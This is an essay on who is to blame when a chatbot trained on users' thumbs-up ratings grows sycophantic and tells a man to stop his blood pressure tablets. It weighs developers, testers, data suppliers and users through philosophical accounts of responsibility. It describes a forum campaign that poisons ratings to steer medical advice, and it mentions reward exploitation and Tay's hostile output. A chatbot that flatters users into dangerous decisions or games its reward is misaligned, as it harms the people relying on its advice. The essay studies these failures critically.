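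Each of the 300 bad ratings scores 1/201, because 200 others would have to be removed before it became decisive. If we treat each member as a cause instead, each scores 1/21, because twenty others would have to drop out before one member became decisive. If we treat the whole campaign as a single cause, it scores 1, because removing it removes every bad rating.

These scores add up to about 1.5 across the 300 bad ratings, so they are not shares of the effect. The measure also doesn't account for how many others were equally necessary. The only voter in an election gets the same score as each of the 100 people who outvote 99 others. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The Shapley value would give each bad rating 1/300 of the effect, so the shares would add up to one.

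They also define a degree of blame, which depends on what someone believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

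Suppose a forum member thought there was a one in four chance that the developer would use the ratings, and expected the forum to supply just enough of them to change the model. His degree of blame would be 1/4, even if the developer's filters later discarded every rating. The retired teacher who clicked "like" on a kind answer about her divorce had no idea that her click might affect advice about blood pressure, so her degree of blame would be 0.

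Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be calculated from what a person ought to have believed. They describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure without knowing that it is dangerous for such people. His blame is 0 if it is calculated from his own beliefs, but high if he should have known of the danger and checked. A developer that had never considered whether ratings could encourage flattery might be in the same position. The formula does not determine what the doctor or the developer should have known, so someone still has to decide that.

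### Whether the numbers can serve as shares of blame

The best reason to use these numbers is that people will divide the blame anyway, often by guesswork or by accepting the first public account, and a calculation at least lets others challenge its assumptions. There is also some evidence that such measures resemble ordinary judgement. In experiments described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple test of whether one person's action had been necessary. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, and cites earlier work by Ferey and Dehez that used it to divide damages. It also notes the philosopher David Cooper's view that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided.

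Any such number depends on a baseline. The 24 points in the example measure the increase over the previous model, so they leave out any sycophancy that model already had. This would matter a great deal for GPT-4o, which was already sycophantic before the April update. The baseline for a bad rating could be no rating or an honest rating of the same answer, and the choice can change the result. In Goodfire's experiment, removing the suspicious pairs cut harmful answers by 63 per cent, but keeping them and reversing their labels cut them by 78 per cent.

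The result also depends on what counts as one cause. With ratings, memory and fresh data as three causes, ratings get 11.7 of the 24 points, slightly less than half. Suppose instead that one team built memory and fresh data as a single project, and we count that project as one cause. Ratings then add 4 points if they come first and 21 if they come second, an average of 12.5, and the project gets the other 11.5. Ratings now account for more than half, although the AI model behaves exactly as before. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns that its Shapley scores compare participants within one model of events and are not meant for comparison between different models of events.

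Even with an agreed baseline and list of causes, the numbers don't measure fault. The 11.7 points for ratings are not the users' share of the blame, because the developer decided to use the ratings, as well as to make the other two changes. Adding the users to the calculation does not solve this. Ratings change a model only if people give them and a developer trains on them. If the use of ratings were the only change, the Shapley value would therefore split the resulting 4 points equally between the users and the developer, 2 each. The split would be the same whether the users were saboteurs or people who liked a kind answer, and whether the developer had tested the model carefully or not at all.

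These measurements are better used to check an accusation against someone already shown to be at fault. If the chatbot is nearly as flattering after retraining without the forum's ratings, the developer cannot reasonably claim that the forum caused most of the problem. The developer should also retrain the chatbot with the forum's ratings but without the ordinary ones. If it still tells people to stop taking their tablets, either group's ratings were enough to cause the problem, and the first test alone would have made the forum look harmless.

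## Judging the developer and its data suppliers

Retraining experiments cannot show whether the developer of the April chatbot was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person's actions helped cause the outcome, the person could have known what might follow, and the person was free to act differently. Nobody forces a company to train on thumbs ratings, so disputes about developers are mostly about what they could have known and what they did about it.

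### Six questions about the developer

An investigator can start by asking whether the developer chose to let this kind of input change the model. A company that puts users' approval into its reward formula has made that choice, whatever result it hoped for. If an intruder secretly alters a company's stored ratings, the company did not choose to let the altered ratings change the model, though it may have been careless about security. Grok's imitation of hostile posts is harder to classify, because xAI says it accidentally reactivated the retired instructions that caused it.

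The investigator then asks whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. The developer needed to foresee only that a model trained to please might approve of bad medical decisions, not that one man would have this conversation about his tablets. Whether it could have done so depends partly on the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. Worms were new then, so whether he had been negligent was debatable, but nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse now. Tay changed expectations in the same way. When a program called Delphi, which modelled people's moral judgements, embarrassed its makers, an article for the Carnegie Council argued that anyone half familiar with Tay should have expected it. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Williams and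 colleagues published their experiments in 2024. A developer that began training on thumbs ratings in 2025 could have read about both.

A warning counts most against the developer if it named the problem, came before the release and reached someone who could stop it. Vague unease is weaker evidence of fault, but it is a reason to run a test. Complaints from users and published accounts of other companies' failures are warnings too.

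How much work prevention would have taken also matters. Suppose the developer could have asked the April candidate 200 questions about medication, 20 times each, and had a pharmacist read the worrying answers, all in two days. That is little work for a product that gives health advice to millions of people. But after an accident, the one test that would have caught it always looks easy, and the developer might have run thousands of other tests. A fairer question is whether a sensible test plan, written before anyone knew about the stroke, would have included questions about stopping medication. For a general chatbot, it surely would.

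The fifth question is how fast the developer noticed the harm and acted. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, doubted that Microsoft deserved much credit for shutting Tay down within a day, because it was unclear whether the company was reacting to the tweets or to the public outcry. They thought people should have monitored Tay closely enough to keep the public from ever seeing an offensive tweet. That would have meant approving tweets before publication. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, reports that Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, which is more than one a second. At ten seconds per tweet, Microsoft would have needed about a dozen reviewers working at any one time. It could have afforded that, or made Tay slower. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't read every answer before it goes out, but it can read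 samples, especially in the days after an update. How well the developer carries out the repair also matters. Microsoft accidentally released Tay again a week later, on March 30, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

The last question is who gained from the feedback. The developer gets free training data and, if the training works, users who come back more often. Gaining this way isn't wrong, but a company that profits from a risk has little reason to complain about the cost of precautions. The gain may also explain why staff ignored a warning. If the April candidate had raised daily visits, the person who approved it had a reason not to examine the cause too closely.

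### Is ignorance an excuse?

Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse and overlooked one. Miller and colleagues argue that a company releasing software that learns from the public should expect to overlook something. Their argument has five steps:

1. Learning software changes its own program in response to the people who use it. The code of ordinary software stays fixed after release, so some of its makers understand it well enough to trace an error. Nobody understands learning software that well, however competent they are.
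2. People can therefore always lead such software into behaviour that its makers did not plan. This weakness comes with learning and is not a slip in one product.
3. The makers know this, or ought to. Miller and colleagues had published warnings in 2008 and 2011, and Microsoft's filters and stress tests suggest that it knew Tay could cause harm.
4. Someone who releases a product while knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk. So "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".
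5. The makers of learning software that deals with the public therefore owe more care than the makers of ordinary software.

They propose four duties. Developers should control what the software learns from at first, for example by working with volunteers. Lawmakers should protect the public with something like the review boards that approve university research on people. Developers should be open about what they don't know about their software. Developers should also test and filter more than they would with ordinary software, and wait longer before release. The comparison with research on people also fits A/B tests, because users may not know they are in a trial.

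The first step does not quite fit today's chatbots. Miller and colleagues had in mind software that changes while people are using it, but ChatGPT's weights stay the same between releases, and OpenAI can test each version for as long as it likes before release. If Tay did learn from its users, Microsoft could say that Tay had changed since it was tested. A developer that retrains in batches is harder to excuse, because it releases the same model it tested, or could have tested.

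One objection is that nobody can foresee every misuse. Scherer had some sympathy for designers, because rules of politeness depend on the situation and culture and change over time. He added that a warning label would not have deterred Tay's trolls. But he saw problems with blaming mainly the public. Thousands of people may each teach a system a little, some without realising it, and it may be impossible to find out who taught it what.

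Miller and colleagues answer that even if Microsoft could not anticipate this attack, it should have anticipated that Tay might do something unanticipated. That is true of every learning system, so it can't settle who was at fault. If knowing that something might go wrong were enough, a developer that tested for a year would be as much at fault as one that tested for an afternoon. The argument is a convincing reason to take more precautions, but to find a particular developer at fault, an investigator also has to name a reasonable precaution against that kind of harm that the developer failed to take. That precaution could be switching off Tay's ability to repeat whatever a user dictated, or asking the April chatbot the 200 questions about medication.

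Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf were later more lenient towards careful developers. In *When AI Moves Downstream* (2023), they discuss the philosopher Goetze's idea of "vicarious responsibility", which resembles the shame parents may feel over something their child did. They insist that developers have a duty to anticipate problems and reduce the risks before release, and that those who fail to do so are more directly responsible. But they accept that vicarious responsibility may be the right description for some developers of learning systems.

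A second objection is that this standard would forbid useful products. Scherer pointed out that restrictions meant to keep a system from learning bad things may also keep it from learning good ones. Miller and colleagues deny being Luddites and say they only want responsible experiments, but their record is mixed. In 2011 they wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable" and wanted limits on the use of neural networks, which would have ruled out every modern chatbot. They offered Candid, a social network whose software learned to score people's posts and block the nasty ones, as a better model than Tay. Candid's software was safer because it published nothing of its own, but it could not replace a chatbot because people could not talk to it.

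The four duties are much less restrictive than those earlier remarks. A developer can collect ratings, train a new version privately, test it, release it to a few people who have agreed to take part, and watch what happens. Cursor's programming model learned from its users and still got better, partly because the company noticed when the model began exploiting the reward. The main drawback of the duties is delay. A developer that releases a new version every few hours would have to slow down or automate most of its tests, and it may lose some business to a less careful rival.

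### The responsibility gap

Miller and colleagues treat unpredictability as a reason to hold developers to a higher standard. Thirteen years earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias drew almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they know about and can control. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for how he uses it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither can know what it will do.

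One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lifts would learn in that building. The wait was not necessarily a defect either, because lifts that learn by trial and error have to make some mistakes. Matthias says the maker of such a machine hands over part of the control to its surroundings, which may include many users. Society can then either give up learning machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

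This argument does little to defend a developer whose users taught its chatbot to flatter. People blame such a developer mainly for deciding to release a model with that tendency, and few would blame it for failing to predict one particular sentence. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for a similar decision, selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this a different point.

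*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* describes how others have denied the responsibility gap, accepted it or tried to fill it. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates one, while *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the counterexample of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew the risk when he decided to drive. Similarly, people who use an autonomous weapon or a self-driving car can't predict its next decision, but they know what kinds of accident it can cause. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It also identifies the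 user as the most obvious person to hold responsible. That makes sense for a military commander but not for the man with the tablets, who didn't know that the chatbot's maker had started training it for approval. In his case, the developer is responsible, like the driver, because it knew the risk.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible. He argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation. After an accident with an AI system, engineers, testers, regulators and users may all owe one. Having this duty to explain, and sometimes to apologise,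 doesn't mean that someone was at fault. A developer whose staff took every reasonable precaution should still explain to the man's family what happened.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, say that Matthias noticed only one of several problems. All four of the gaps they describe could arise from the April update:

- Perhaps nobody is to blame for the answer, because nobody could have predicted it. This is the gap Matthias described.
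- The developer's staff may be unable to explain to the family, or to each other, why the model answered as it did.
- If a public health service had adopted the chatbot, its officials might be unable to justify the advice to citizens, because a private company holds the details.
- Perhaps nobody at the developer thought it was their job to ask how a change in the reward would affect medical advice.

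The first three gaps concern what people can say after harm occurs. The last exists before any harm, and a company can close it by giving someone the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reject the fatalism they find in Matthias. They argue that a manager who allows a car on the road, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, can be to blame for that decision. For every important action of a system, they want at least one person involved in designing or using it to understand the system's limits and accept that others may hold them responsible. They also want the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. A chatbot trained for approval responds to what the man likes hearing instead of his wish to stay healthy.

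Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are equally critical of people who think the gap is no problem. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves engineers to decide how much care is enough, which is the hard part. Experts may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect, and the rest of society may reasonably disagree. This matters for chatbots because developers often defend themselves by appealing to industry practice. Even if no company tests for sycophancy, a developer that doesn't test for it may still be taking too little care.

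### Does the gap survive a release decision?

Matthias's argument depends on machines that learn while they work, with no boundary between training and use. A developer that retrains on ratings has such a boundary. Its staff choose the reward signal, set its weight, look at the resulting model and approve the release. At each point they can measure what the model tends to do and can stop. Matthias also says society can't do without learning machines, but the developer of the April chatbot could easily have done without the April update, because it had the March version, which gave good advice.

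He replies to the point about measurement that knowing 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error by a particular lift. If the developer had tested the April chatbot thoroughly and found that it encouraged people to stop their medication in one answer out of 100,000, nobody could have known that the man would get that answer. Whether anyone was at fault would then depend on whether that rate was acceptable and whether the developer could easily have lowered it. But if the chatbot did this in one answer out of five, the man's answer was to be expected, and the developer would have known about the problem if it had looked.

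So the gap remains only for harm that nobody had good reason to look for, in a model that the developer had tested well. A model that treats gullible users differently from everyone else, while scoring normally on public benchmarks, might once have been an example. Now that Williams and colleagues have published the finding that this can happen, a developer training on user approval has a reason to test for it. The gap could widen again if companies let software choose the reward weights and approve releases, though even then some person would have decided to stop checking.

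### Many hands

Neither a data pipeline nor a chatbot can deserve blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* explains that there is no point in holding something responsible if it can't feel the effect of punishment or anger. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) argued that society should make sure bots never become responsible, and praised Microsoft for accepting responsibility for Tay instead of blaming the bot. But a developer like Microsoft is made up of thousands of people, so dividing its share of the blame among them requires finding out who decided what.

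Judging the developer and its data suppliers is hard because so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that no one seems responsible for the result. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She saw it as one of four barriers to accountability, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues recount in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. All four have counterparts in AI, where a company can say that its model is a joint effort, that all models make mistakes, that the AI misbehaved, and that the terms of service warned everyone.

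A harm can have many contributors without leaving a responsibility gap. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had left the doors open because he was asleep, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. Several people were at fault, and the difficulty was working out how much each had contributed. The remedy is to look at each person's decisions separately.

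| Who | What they decide | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Product managers | What counts as success, and when a version launches | Launching despite a specific warning, or rewarding return visits without asking what causes them |
| Training teams | Which feedback to use and how much it counts | Giving approval more weight without checking what else changes |
| Testers | What to test and report | Skipping an agreed test, or softening a bad result |
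| Annotation firms, which hire people to rate answers | Who rates, and how much time they get | Hiding careless work, or ignoring the instructions |
| Platforms supplying posts | Which posts to supply, and how to describe them | Concealing known manipulation, or supplying posts without permission |
| Deployers | Whether the model suits their customers | Offering it untested, or ignoring complaints |

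People in large projects often excuse themselves by saying that their part was tiny or that someone else would have done it. Grodzinsky and colleagues report that Widder and colleagues heard both excuses from programmers working on free software for making deepfakes. Neither excuse is convincing. Kiener, following the philosopher Zimmerman, denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If both the training lead and the product manager knew that the April model gave dangerous advice, each is fully to blame for going along with it.

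Blame may also fall on the wrong people. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who take the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. They are often the people nearest to the failure. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and three of them died. One operator had ignored an error message because the machine produced so many cryptic messages, most of them harmless, that she had learned to disregard them. She was the obvious person to accuse, but faulty software, poor testing and exaggerated claims about reliability had all contributed, and other people were responsible for those.

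In model training, testers and low-paid annotators are likely to be in the crumple zone, where people take the blame for failures they had little control over. According to an article on AIhub, such people also prevent most failures without being noticed, while the AI is credited with being reliable. A tester may therefore be known only for the one bad version they missed, even after stopping nine others.

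### A tester who warned and lost

Suppose that a week before the April release, a tester puts 40 questions about medication to both the candidate and the March version. Six of the candidate's answers encourage people to stop taking their tablets, and none of the March version's do. If the two versions were equally likely to give such answers, the chance that all six would come from the candidate would be about 1.3 per cent. The tester sends the answers to the product manager and asks for one more day to run 2,000 questions. The manager replies that users in the A/B test loved the candidate and that the team can look into the problem for the next version, and the release goes ahead.

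The manager is clearly at fault. He had a specific warning before the release, he could have delayed it, and the delay would have lasted a day. The favourable A/B test does not excuse him, because it measured only what users liked. The training lead is also at fault if she raised the weight on approval without asking for any medical tests. The tester did her job. On Kiener's account, she may have to explain her part to the family, but she has a good explanation.

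Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If the tester had written only that the model seemed slightly off, as some testers did before the GPT-4o launch, the manager would be less at fault. If he received 30 urgent warnings a week and most were false alarms, he would resemble the Therac-25 operator, and more of the blame would belong to whoever designed that process. If his boss had fixed the date and forbidden any delay, the boss would deserve most of the blame, provided the warning had reached him. If the tester had later signed a report saying that the candidate passed, without mentioning the six answers, she would share the blame, though less so if the manager had threatened her job.

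It is harder to say whether she should have gone over the manager's head. Six dangerous answers out of 40 were serious enough to justify it, and if the company had a safety team with the power to stop a release, she should probably have told them. If her only remaining option was to go to a newspaper and lose her career, doing so would have been admirable, but it would be unfair to blame her for not doing it. The company could have spared her that choice by letting testers stop a release until someone senior had answered their warning in writing.

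### What data suppliers and deployers owe

A developer may say that it merely used the data it was given. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a comparable case from March 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Sam Altman wrote that a bug in an open source library had caused the problem and that the company felt awful. Grodzinsky and colleagues read this as shifting responsibility to the library's authors. That seems harsh, since a company can name a cause without denying fault, but they are right to treat choosing data for a model as a kind of programming. A developer that trains on ratings it bought has chosen those ratings and is still responsible for checking them.

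A data supplier's responsibility depends on what it could know and control. Grodzinsky and colleagues judge whether a software maker shares responsibility for what others later do with its product by looking at several features, including how risky the software is, how sensitive its data are, and whether its purpose is general or special. The maker of a compiler, a tool that turns code into runnable programs, has little responsibility for the programs people write with it, while the maker of software that matches DNA samples has much more responsibility for how it is used. They say the same reasoning applies to data. A platform that supplies millions of posts on every subject is like the compiler maker, but a firm that collects ratings of medical answers for a health chatbot is closer to the maker of the DNA software, because it knows what the ratings are for and who might get hurt.

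A supplier should have permission to pass the data on, describe honestly where they came from, and report any manipulation it has noticed. The platform hosting the forum would be at fault for concealing the members' plan if it had found out about it and sold their posts to the developer as ordinary medical discussion. If it knew nothing of the plan, it would have contributed to the problem without being at fault. Scatter Lab took the private messages used for Luda from its own apps, so it had no supplier to share the blame with.

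An annotation firm should give its workers enough time and check their work. It is at fault if it promises careful medical review and then pays people to click through an answer every five seconds. If the developer instructed annotators to prefer warm and supportive answers, and they did, whoever wrote the instructions is at fault. An individual annotator who follows a bad rule for low pay is in much the same position as the Therac-25 operator.

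A deployer usually knows less than the developer about how a model learned and more about who will use it. The pharmacy chain could not have known that the developer had changed the reward formula, but it knew that its customers took prescription drugs and would ask about them. It therefore had a duty to test the chatbot on such questions, which it did in March. It should also have asked the developer for notice of updates, or for the right to stay on a version it had tested. If the developer refused, the chain could have rerun its March questions every night at very little cost.

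The chain is easy to excuse for the first day of the April update, but much harder to excuse by June, when it had been offering the new version for weeks. The man got his bad answer in April. If the chain had noticed the change in May, it could have switched off the chatbot and told customers who had asked about their medication to speak to a pharmacist, and he might have started taking his tablets again before the stroke.

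## Judging the users

The developer of the April chatbot trained it on users' ratings, so some of those users may share the blame for what it told the man with the tablets. The retired teacher and the forum members all clicked thumbs up, and their clicks would look alike in a log. Whether any of them did wrong depends mostly on what they knew and what they were trying to do.

### When a user is to blame

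It is fair to blame a user for harm done by a changed model if all four of these are true:

1. The user knew, or should have known, that the input could change the model's answers to other people.
2. The user meant to cause harm, or disregarded an obvious risk of it.
3. The user had a real choice.
4. The user took part in what caused the harm.

*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) discusses two examples that the philosopher Virginia Held used in 1970 to show how responsibility depends on knowledge. Someone who throws a bomb through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even without knowing that anyone was at home. Someone who rings a doorbell is not responsible if, unknown to them, another person has wired it to a bomb. An ordinary thumbs up is like ringing the doorbell. Even a user who knows that developers train on ratings is unlikely to guess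 that rewarding sympathy about a divorce could change advice about blood pressure. OpenAI's testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch, and it would be odd to expect more foresight from an ordinary user.

What someone should have known depends on the evidence they had. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) separates acts that are wrong given all the facts from acts that are wrong given what the person had reason to believe. Only the second kind deserves blame. Hitler's parents could not have known what having a child would lead to, so nobody blames them for having him. Parfit adds that unreasonable beliefs don't justify an act. A forum member may sincerely think that blood pressure tablets are poison and that he is saving lives. He is less to blame than someone who knows better, but he could easily have found out what the tablets do. He also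 chose to manipulate strangers in secret when he could have argued with them openly.

A user may have no real choice if, for example, an employer that sells herbal remedies threatens to fire staff who don't rate answers. Most raters don't face such pressure.

The fourth condition matters when a campaign fails. Suppose two members each give five dishonest ratings, and the developer's filter happens to discard one member's. On what Parfit calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on the harm a person did, so the member whose ratings were discarded is less guilty. On the Kantian View, which Parfit prefers, blame depends only on what the person intended and tried to do, so both members are equally guilty. He admits that people's feelings tend to follow the Causal View. A father who has left his baby in the bath may think, as he runs upstairs, that he doesn't yet know how badly he has acted.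 An investigator can avoid choosing between these views by saying whether they blame someone for the attempt or for the harm.

### Five users

The organiser of the forum's campaign is the easiest to judge. She wrote the plan, chose medical advice as the target and recruited the others, so she is to blame for their ratings as well as her own. She would be less to blame for something she didn't ask for or expect, such as a member using the same accounts to make the chatbot racist.

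One of the organiser's followers thought the plan was hilarious, gave five ratings one evening and forgot about it. He didn't want anyone to have a stroke, but he ignored an obvious risk, since the plan was to get a chatbot to talk people out of taking their medicine. He is clearly at fault, though less than the organiser. It would be different if he were 13, or if she had told him that they were helping the developer to correct a mistake.

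A researcher might give the same ratings to find out whether such an attack works. She knows what ratings can do and has chosen freely, so she should be judged on how she handles the risk. Hillel and colleagues trained their own copies of open models on poisoned ratings, so the public was not exposed to the results. A test on a live product is harder to defend, but it might be acceptable if the researcher had the developer's permission, used few ratings, and rewarded a harmless falsehood, such as the existence of an imaginary animal. If she rewarded bad medical advice to make her paper more striking, her good purpose would do very little to excuse her.

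The retired teacher is not to blame for rewarding a warm answer, since she did not know what it might lead to. A user could also approve of plainly dangerous advice and still be innocent. In interviews described in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people compared manipulative chatbot answers with neutral ones. One answer praised a user for stopping medication, much like the answer in the invented case. Several participants took the praise as natural, and one called it "heart-warming". When that participant saw a more responsible answer beside it, she wondered whether stopping might be wrong and felt that the first answer had deceived her.

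The hardest person to judge is one who suffers harm from a model after rewarding the kind of answer that caused it. Imagine a student who has hardly slept for a week and thinks his flatmates are plotting against him. Every night the chatbot agrees, every night he gives it a thumbs up, and in the end he abandons his degree. His ratings may have made the next version slightly worse for other people. But he believed the answers, and his condition made it harder for him to doubt them, so he does not meet the conditions for blame. Nor did he accept the harm by approving of the answers, any more than a patient who thanks a careless doctor accepts the injury. (Whether a court should reduce his compensation because of his own carelessness is a separate question.)

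*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, by Voinea, Register and colleagues, approaches such cases by comparing chatbots with novels and video games, partly on how much control their creators have over the user's experience. A novelist can't rewrite the next chapter to suit one unhappy reader who liked the last one, but a chatbot can respond to everything the student says, and its developer can train it to please people like him.

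### "My rating made no difference"

A campaign member may admit to bad intentions and still say that his one rating among millions made no difference. He could mean that its effect was tiny, or that it had no effect because the other members had already supplied enough ratings.

Parfit attacked this sort of excuse in *Reasons and Persons*. According to Brown, in *Parfit Reasons and Persons*, the mistakes he identified included ignoring tiny chances that affect very many people, and assuming that effects too small to notice can't make an act wrong. His best-known example is the Harmless Torturers. Each torturer used to turn the switch on one victim's machine many times, causing severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks the torturers act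 just as wrongly as they used to, because each still adds the same total amount of pain.

The same arithmetic works for ratings. Suppose 1 per cent of the model's answers to people who ask about their tablets discourage them from taking the tablets, and the forum's 200 ratings raise that to 5 per cent. If 100,000 people ask, the campaign causes 4,000 extra bad answers. If every rating contributes equally, one rating adds only 0.02 percentage points to each person's risk of a bad answer, which nobody would notice. But it causes 20 bad answers on average, and a member who gave five ratings caused 100.

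The main objection to Parfit's example is that pain can't get worse without anyone feeling it, so the torturers' individual acts do no harm. Parfit disagreed but accepted that people may doubt his view. The objection is much weaker when applied to ratings, because although any given person has only a small chance of getting an additional bad answer, each such answer reaches somebody who can read it and act on it.

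By this arithmetic, the retired teacher may also have caused a few bad answers, but she is not to blame because she had no reason to expect them.

A member whose ratings had no effect is harder to answer. Suppose again that 100 bad ratings are enough to change the model and the forum supplies 300. Parfit at first thought such cases required looking at what people do together. Petersson explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit considered it a mistake to think that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. By 1988 Parfit had decided that his earlier view was the mistaken one. He imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither man shortened his life, so neither shot, taken alone, made things worse for him.

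He could still explain why the men deserve blame. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each had made the other more likely to do so, and they agreed before there were more shots than needed. A forum member who writes "I'm in" encourages the others in the same way. And a member who isn't certain that the campaign will have more ratings than it needs has a reason to hold back, since that might keep the total below 100.

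The remaining case is a member who joins silently, knowing that the count has already passed 100. Parfit would have to look at the member's motives. Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity gives a more direct answer.

### Taking part in a shared plan

Kutz developed his theory around the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part but hardly any individually affected how many people died. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) argues that each airman is accountable for the firestorm because he intended to do his part in the raid. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine contrasts the airmen with someone at home in Iowa. Levine would not accuse an individual airman of homicide, but would think badly of one who said he didn't care what had happened because he hadn't changed the death toll.

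On this view, the silent member is accountable for what the forum did because he meant his ratings to be part of its plan. The retired teacher is like the person in Iowa. Thousands of other people also rewarded warm answers, but she was not trying to achieve anything together with those people.

The legal philosopher Gardner objects that accomplices, too, must make a difference, by changing how the people they help act. On this view, a member who encouraged nobody and whose ratings changed nothing is not an accomplice. Kutz replies in *Causeless complicity* (2007) that it is enough that the help could have made a difference, because people often help when there is already too much help or still too little. Gardner seems right that a person who changed nothing has a weaker connection to the man's stroke. But even on Gardner's view, such a member can be to blame for trying, so the dispute affects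 what he is guilty of more than whether he did wrong.

Kutz's emphasis on intention could also excuse the follower who joined for fun, since he might say he was laughing at the plan and never shared its aim. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) therefore extends the principle to people who knowingly take part in a collective harm, even if they fail to contribute to it. This clearly covers the follower. It might also cover an independent user who understands that rewarding dangerous flattery could hurt others and does it anyway, but it doesn't cover users who don't know about the risk.

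### Can an unorganised crowd be responsible?

In a 1970 paper, Held asked whether a group of strangers can be responsible for failing to act. In Schmid's version of her main example, a bully beats up a defenceless person in a subway car. No single passenger could stop him safely, but any two could, and nobody moves. Held thought the passengers were responsible for failing to act as a group, and that each therefore shared that responsibility, perhaps in very different proportions. Her theory could seem to imply that chatbot users are to blame for not getting together to prevent the April update.

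Schmid has two objections to the way Held passes the group's responsibility on to its members. First, no passenger could have subdued the bully alone, so it makes no sense to blame each of them for not doing so. Blaming each for not gathering the others is reasonable, but that individual failure doesn't explain how the group failed. Second, he imagines a passenger who calls the police, asks everyone for help and gets no response. The group still failed, but she did nothing wrong. Schmid thinks that strangers can be responsible together if they are jointly aware both of what is happening and that it is up to them to act. If one of them then refuses, the blame falls on that person.

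Independent raters do not meet even the starting conditions of the subway case. The passengers can see the victim and each other, and they know what needs doing, whereas a chatbot user sees one conversation, doesn't know how strangers are rating theirs, and has no sign that anything is wrong. If hundreds of people read the forum's plan and nobody told the developer, however, each would be individually at fault, because any one of them could have sent a warning alone, and there would be no need to decide whether a crowd can be responsible.

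### Do users get the model they vote for?

A developer could accept that no ordinary user is to blame and still argue that users as a whole chose the model they got. Some evidence supports this. People in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 8 of the 25 participants who recognised exaggerated flattery as manipulative still preferred it. Across all 11 kinds of manipulation in the study, participants preferred the manipulative answer in 57 of the 310 cases in which they recognised the manipulation.

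But a thumbs up is not much like a vote, because a voter knows that an election is taking place and who the candidates are. A rating counts as informed consent to training only if users understand that the developer will train on it and roughly what that could do to the model. Users learn neither by clicking a button under an answer about a divorce. With some chatbots, rating an answer can even put the conversation into training after the user has opted out of training. Users also don't decide how much their approval will count relative to accuracy.

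People who never rate answers can also be harmed. Most answers get no rating, and the pharmacy chain's customers may use a model trained on other people's ratings without contributing any. Even if 98 per cent of users knowingly voted for a more flattering chatbot, they could not consent on behalf of the rest to advice that might kill them.

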